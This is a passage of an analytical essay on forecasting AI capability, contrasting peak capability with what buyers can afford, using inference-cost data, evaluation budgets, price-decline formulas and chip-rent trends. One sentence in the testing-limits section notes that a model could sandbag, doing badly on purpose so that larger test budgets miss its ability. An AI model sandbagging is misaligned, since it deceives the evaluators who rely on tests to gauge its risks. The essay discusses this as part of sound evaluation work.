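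The agents generated about 130 billion output tokens on this problem. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, or about $650 per agent. The cost of running the internal model may have been quite different, but the calculation suggests that the bill was large because there were so many agents, not because each one was extraordinarily expensive.

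The proof is strong evidence about peak capability but very little evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI's customers couldn't buy the model, and few of them could have paid for 10,000 agents. OpenAI's staff also helped to organise the search. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, collected the most useful ideas with Codex, the company's coding tool, and passed them between groups. A computer could check the proof, which gave the agents an unusually good way to confirm a success. One solution to a problem that OpenAI picked out as promising also doesn't show how often the model would solve other problems.

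The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI took a research direction from his work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work, though it concedes that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products could have helped improve its models. If the agents did benefit from such a hint, the run makes them look more capable than they would have been without it.

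The run is still a warning for safety testers, because a government with access to a similar model could spend $6.5 million on one important target. A test that gave a single agent a few dollars' worth of tokens would be a poor guide to what that spending could achieve.

### Limits of testing at the peak

A costly demonstration can make the near-term danger look greater than it is. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the first human-level models would have less impact if they needed a lot of inference to reach that level. Responding too early is expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs, according to Constantin.

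This objection is a good reason to publish the price alongside the peak, but not to stop looking for the peak. The objection is weak in cybersecurity so far, since even the most expensive of AISI's attempts in the March study cost less than $60.

Tests of public models can miss abilities that laboratories already have. OpenAI started training its Navier–Stokes model on 28 August, put it to work four days later, and switched the agents to a further-trained version before they had finished. A test of OpenAI's best public model that week would not have measured what either version could do. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed publicly. But a model can produce results well before that deadline,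 as OpenAI's agents did when they found their proof in less than four days.

Public models also come with safeguards that hide some of their abilities. For *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI tested models on its hardest simulated network with those safeguards switched off. The two Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The results show what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards, not what an ordinary customer could do.

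No finite budget can prove that a model has reached its ceiling. A curve may go flat because of the way the test works. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, more than 90% of runs on four of the five tests ended this way. The models had stopped producing new answers long before they used up their tokens, and better tools or instructions might have helped them produce more. A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and a bigger budget wouldn't reveal that.

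### Reporting several budgets

AISI and McFadyen et al. propose that evaluators publish a curve of scores across a wide range of budgets instead of a single score. The low end of the curve shows what people with little money could do, and the high end shows what a well-funded group could do. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the last score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. Evaluators would also report how many answers a model could submit and whether it received feedback. They would compare old and new models at equal budgets.

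Evaluators can get much of this information from the largest runs alone by counting a success as a failure at any budget it exceeded, as METR did for its chart. This method is imperfect, because an agent told it has only 10 million tokens may work differently from one told it has 50 million.

Irregular suggests also reporting the *cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the token limit is very low, because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the limit rises, then rises again once agents use most of the extra tokens on hopeless attempts. The lowest point is a useful estimate of what an attacker would have to pay, while the success rate at the largest budget is a better guide to peak capability.

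AISI is also trying to define *minimum informative budgets* by checking when a larger budget stops enabling a model to complete new tasks. Large runs are expensive to repeat across many tasks, so AISI is developing ways to predict their results from smaller ones. In its example, the success rate rises from 5% to 30% between 2 million and 50 million tokens, or by about 5.4 points per doubling. If that pace continued, the model would reach about 48% at 500 million tokens. But the curve could level off sooner, or a newer model could follow a different pattern, so testers should still do large runs on the most dangerous tasks.

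The largest budget should also reflect what an attacker could spend. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons refers to a team with millions of dollars, and a few attempts at $60 each would cover only a tiny part of what such a team could try.

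## When do the two curves give different forecasts?

Two forecasters who agree on every measurement can still give different dates if one is predicting when any AI will be able to do a task and the other is predicting when a particular buyer will be able to pay for it. The gap between their dates depends on how far the starting price is above the buyer's budget and how fast the price falls.

### From a price gap to a delay

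Suppose an ability first appears at k times what a buyer can pay, and its price then falls by a factor of r each year. After D years the price is k/r^D times the budget. The buyer can afford it when r^D equals k, so the delay in years is

D = ln k / ln r

The table uses the yearly rates that Roodman and Bye found: 75-fold for newly reached scores, 13-fold on average and 4.7-fold for scores two years old.

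| Yearly fall in price | Delay if k = 10 | Delay if k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75-fold | 6 months | 13 months |
| 13-fold | 11 months | 22 months |
| 4.7-fold | 18 months | 36 months |

If the rate slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over an ability's first two years, the delay is about seven months for a k of 10 and 16 months for a k of 100. For a k of 1,000, the delay is about two years and eight months if the rate stays at 4.7-fold after the first two years.

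The costlier run of o3 on ARC-AGI-1 shows how easily a forecaster can get k wrong. Its k was about 900 relative to human cost, so the formula puts parity 19 months later at the 75-fold rate and 2.7 years later at the 13-fold rate. By the earlier date, a model with a similar score was already far cheaper than a person, partly because the costlier run had been so inefficient. The cheaper run scored somewhat lower, but its k of about five gives a delay of only eight months at the 13-fold rate. A forecaster should take k from the cheapest known way of getting a result, which may not be the most publicized one.

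The delays would be much longer at the rate of price decline in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which combines about 21,000 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms, or about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%). With ln r at 0.51, a k of 10 means a delay of 4.5 years. That rate describes the whole range of models on sale. The rate for the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability fits the formula better. It was 0.46 or 0.84 a year, depending on the level, which gives a delay of 5 or 2.7 years respectively.

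Roodman and Bye's rates are probably the better guide for a new ability. They measure the cost of a result, so they include savings from models that need fewer tokens. Also, several models had already passed both of Zhu's capability levels by January 2025, and prices fall more slowly for older abilities. Zhu also tried to measure the cost per completed task but couldn't establish a decline. That series covers only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's data, and Zhu says the series can't be used to test Epoch AI's result.

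Zhu's data also show that the formula works only for buyers who change models. Almost all the decline in prices came from new models, while listed prices for models already on sale fell 7% a year. At that rate, a buyer who stayed with one model would wait more than 30 years for its price to fall tenfold. A company that needs six months to approve each new model should add that time to the delay.

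The price also falls in steps. Half of the decline in Zhu's main index came in two months of 2025, when the index first included models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall. The formula therefore gives an average, and the actual date depends on when somebody releases a suitable cheap model.

Safety testers can use the same formula in reverse. A tester must spend r^D times a buyer's budget to see an ability D years before that buyer can afford it. If r is 13, six months' warning costs 3.6 times the buyer's budget, one year's warning 13 times and two years' warning 169 times. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the tension between these two trends as a challenge for anyone preparing for the next abilities. The calculation assumes that today's models can reach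 the ability with extra spending. If their performance has already stopped improving with spending, a larger test budget won't reveal the ability.

### If the cost ratio rises

On METR's software tasks, successful runs cost about 3% of what a person would charge, so k is far below one and there is no delay. If that ratio stays flat as tasks get longer, the price of inference will never hold back an employer on such tasks. If it grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches 100% after

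ln(1/0.03) / ln g

years. That is 3.2 years if the ratio triples annually and 1.5 years if it rises tenfold.

Many employers would reach their limit sooner. If half of an agent's attempts succeed and checking costs 25% of the human price, inference can cost at most another 25% under the break-even rule. In a job that pays $10 an hour, the same computing bill is already 36% of the human price, which exceeds that limit.

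| Employer | Ratio now | Limit | Ratio triples yearly | Ratio rises tenfold yearly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer's work, no failures or checking | 3% | 100% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| Engineer's work, half of attempts fail, checking costs 25% | 3% | 25% | 1.9 years | 11 months |
| Work at $10 an hour, no failures or checking | 36% | 100% | 11 months | 5 months |

Affordable capability would keep improving after that point, but more slowly than the peak. An ability that appears t years after parity starts at g^t times the human cost, so its price takes another t · ln g / ln r years to reach parity. Affordable capability therefore advances at

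1 / (1 + ln g / ln r)

of the speed of the peak. With g at 3 and r at 13, that is 70%. If the longest tasks AI can do at any price grow tenfold a year, the longest that it can do for less than a person would grow fivefold. With Zhu's main rate instead of the 13-fold one, they would grow only about twofold. The lag that Ord predicted would then be large, but it depends on a rise in the cost ratio that METR's data haven't shown.

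### Spending that can't keep growing

A forecast based on the peak will be too early if part of the past trend came from growing budgets that are about to level off. Suppose time horizons grow tenfold a year, and half of that growth, measured in logarithms, comes from spending more on each hour of human work that the model replaces. If that spending stops rising, horizons will grow about 3.2-fold a year. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, horizons would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in autumn 2028 on the old trend and in summer 2030 on the slower one. The one-half share is an assumption. The flat cost ratio suggests that the share is small for METR's tasks, but it could be large for problems on which laboratories run thousands of agents.

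Total spending on computing can't keep growing at its present pace for long. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Three more years of fourfold growth would bring its yearly spending to about $2.6 trillion, more than five times the chipmaker Nvidia's annual revenue at its current pace. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives the $115.8 billion figure for Nvidia's latest quarter.

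This spending covers training and serving customers as well as record attempts, and the forecast depends on which part stops growing. If laboratories stop raising the amount they spend on each task, peak capability grows more slowly, but affordable capability can keep growing as before. If they stop training larger models, both will probably slow, because many of next year's cheap models come from today's expensive ones.

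### More use without a new record

Prices can also fall sharply while peak capability stays the same. A forecaster who watches only the peak would then see no progress, even as AI spread into work that had been too cheap to be worth automating. CatalystNeuro points out that much useful work, such as reading every scientific paper on a topic, needs only a good enough model run many thousands of times. It expects cheaper AI to increase total spending, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

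Something like this happened in 2026, although the records were rising too. 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese report on Nvidia's November earnings call, gives figures from Colette Kress, the company's finance chief. Token prices had fallen almost 60% since May. OpenRouter was handling 35 times as many tokens a week as a year earlier, and 3.5 times as many as three months earlier. Even if the whole price fall had happened in those three months, spending on tokens would have risen about 40%. But OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and some of its growth may have come from customers who used to buy elsewhere.

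Kress's 60% figure and Zhu's flat index for the first seven months of 2026 can both be right. The periods they cover overlap by only about three months, and Kress's figure, as reported, does not adjust for quality. The average token price falls when users move to weaker, cheaper models, even if no ability gets cheaper. A forecaster using the delay formula needs the price of a fixed result.

The number of AI agents depends heavily on which models they run on. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an Epoch AI estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound that assumes cheap models. Forecasts of bulk fraud, routine office work or demand for chips should be based on growth in the number of such agents, which is mostly irrelevant to forecasting when AI will solve a famous open problem.

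### Abilities that only a few laboratories have

An unreleased model can raise peak capability without raising affordable capability. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was not for sale to the public, so affordable capability for that ability was zero on any customer's budget. A forecast of research inside OpenAI should have included the model immediately, but a forecast of employment at other firms should have included it only after its release.

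The wait for access and the wait for a lower price can overlap. If a laboratory keeps a model private for six months while competitors make the same ability cheaper, a buyer with a k of 10 still waits about 11 months at the average rate, so keeping the model private mainly delays buyers who could have paid for it on the first day.

Shortages can restrict access to products that are officially on sale. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026, on-demand rental of every type of AI chip was sold out, and customers who had capacity wouldn't give it up. In November, 东方财富网 linked usage limits at the Chinese developer DeepSeek to tight supplies of computing. Nvidia also rations its newest systems by means other than price. Kress said that it charges all customers the same and checks that a buyer has funding and a building ready before it schedules a delivery. During such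 shortages, listed prices overstate access, because a buyer with enough money may still have to wait.

### When the choice doesn't matter

Both curves give the same date when the buyer can afford a new ability from the start. This was true for METR's software tasks up to early 2026, ignoring the cost of checking and failures. It is also nearly always true for a rich buyer with one valuable goal.

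A short delay can also be too small to matter compared with the other errors in a forecast. For example, METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon covers at least an 11-fold range. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, that range equals more than a year of growth, while a k of 10 delays affordability by about 11 months at the average rate. The choice of curve therefore makes little difference to a question about the 2030s, but it can change the answer from yes to no for a question about the next 12 months.

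If k stays the same for each new ability, the two trends have the same slope and differ by a fixed number of months, so a forecaster who wants only the rate of progress can use whichever has better data. If something else is holding AI back, such as a law or the time people need to check its work, a change in the inference price has little effect on either date.

### Chips, memory and power

The rental price of AI chips rose through most of 2026. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. IntuitionLabs, a technology firm, compared price lists from August and October and found increases of 15% for prepaid H100 time at Amazon and 21% at Runpod, a smaller provider. Kress said that some customers were renewing contracts for H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price,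 and that rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch.

These prices are hard to compare. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the median advertised rate was $3.53, 29% above the transaction rate, and Amazon's on-demand rate was $6.88. Comparing one month's transaction price with the next month's advertised price would therefore show a jump that never happened. Prices for different chips can also move in opposite directions. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the last week of November the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour while the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85.

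Rising memory prices are one reason to expect further increases. Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for computing, cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that contract prices for server memory would rise 13% to 18% in the third quarter of 2026 and keep rising through late 2027. It also cites reports that Nvidia systems shipping in early 2027 will cost 15% to 17% more. Nvidia's purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multi-year orders for memory. Shilov adds that rising costs led the company to revise its pricing for the next financial year.

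Electricity and buildings also limit supply. Kress said that what matters is whether customers can connect the equipment to power in the quarter it arrives. She estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre earns almost $50 billion a year, so opening a quarter earlier is worth more than $10 billion. This gives operators a strong reason to remove delays. Large cloud companies got Nvidia's latest systems running in about one month, down from two for the previous generation.

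If chip rents double once and sellers pass on the whole increase, k doubles and the delay grows by ln 2 / ln r, which is small when prices are otherwise falling fast.

| Yearly fall in price without the shock | Extra delay from one doubling |
| --- | --- |
| 75-fold | 2 months |
| 13-fold | 3 months |
| 4.7-fold | 5 months |
| 1.7-fold (Zhu's main index) | 16 months |

A 17% increase in the cost of Nvidia's systems would add about three weeks at the 13-fold rate. Token prices can fall while chip rents rise because better software and smaller models produce more tokens per hour of chip time. If token prices fell 60% while rents rose 60%, sellers would need four times as many tokens per hour to keep their margins.

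The danger is a shortage that lasts for years and coincides with slow progress in efficiency. If prices fell only threefold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms, a k of 10 would mean a delay of 2.1 years. If rents also doubled every year, prices would fall only 1.5-fold a year and the delay would be 5.7 years.

A shortage would affect peak capability much less. The Navier–Stokes run would have cost about $6.5 million at public prices, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter. Even if chip rents double, a laboratory can reserve enough chips for an important problem and let its ordinary customers pay more or wait. A long shortage would also slow the growth of peak capability if it stopped laboratories from training larger models, but prices would rise first.

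Investors' doubts could slow progress on both curves. If investors stopped covering AI companies' losses, a seller that charges half of its costs would have to double its prices. That would cause the same delay as a doubling of rents. Companies that can't raise money would also train fewer large models. Some financing already depends on guarantees. For example, Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a planned campus in Ohio that will supply OpenAI under 20-year leases.

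### Telling the cases apart

Token use and chip rents can rise in several of these cases, so headlines about them do little to tell the cases apart. The price of a fixed result and the cost per success compared with human work are more informative.

| Observation | Likely case | Curve to use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cost ratio stays low as tasks get longer | Inference cost isn't a limit | Either |
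| The cost ratio rises with each leading model | Growing budgets are driving the peak | Affordable |
| Records stall, but old scores get cheaper and use climbs | Cheap AI is spreading | Affordable |
| Laboratories report results from models that nobody else can use | A few laboratories have the ability | Peak for those laboratories, affordable for others |
| Chip rents rise and fixed scores stop getting cheaper | A shortage has reached buyers | Affordable, with a longer delay |

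A flat price for a few months is weak evidence of a shortage, because prices fall in steps even without one. If several cheap models came out and none lowered the price of reaching a fixed score, that would be stronger evidence.

The most useful missing figure is the cost of a successful run on METR's newer tasks, which take people a day or more. If the cost ratio is still 3%, a typical success on a 27-hour engineering task costs about $100. If the ratio has tripled every year since GPT-5's release in August 2025, a success costs about $380, and if it has risen tenfold a year, about $1,700. Even rough cost data from METR would show which estimate is closest.
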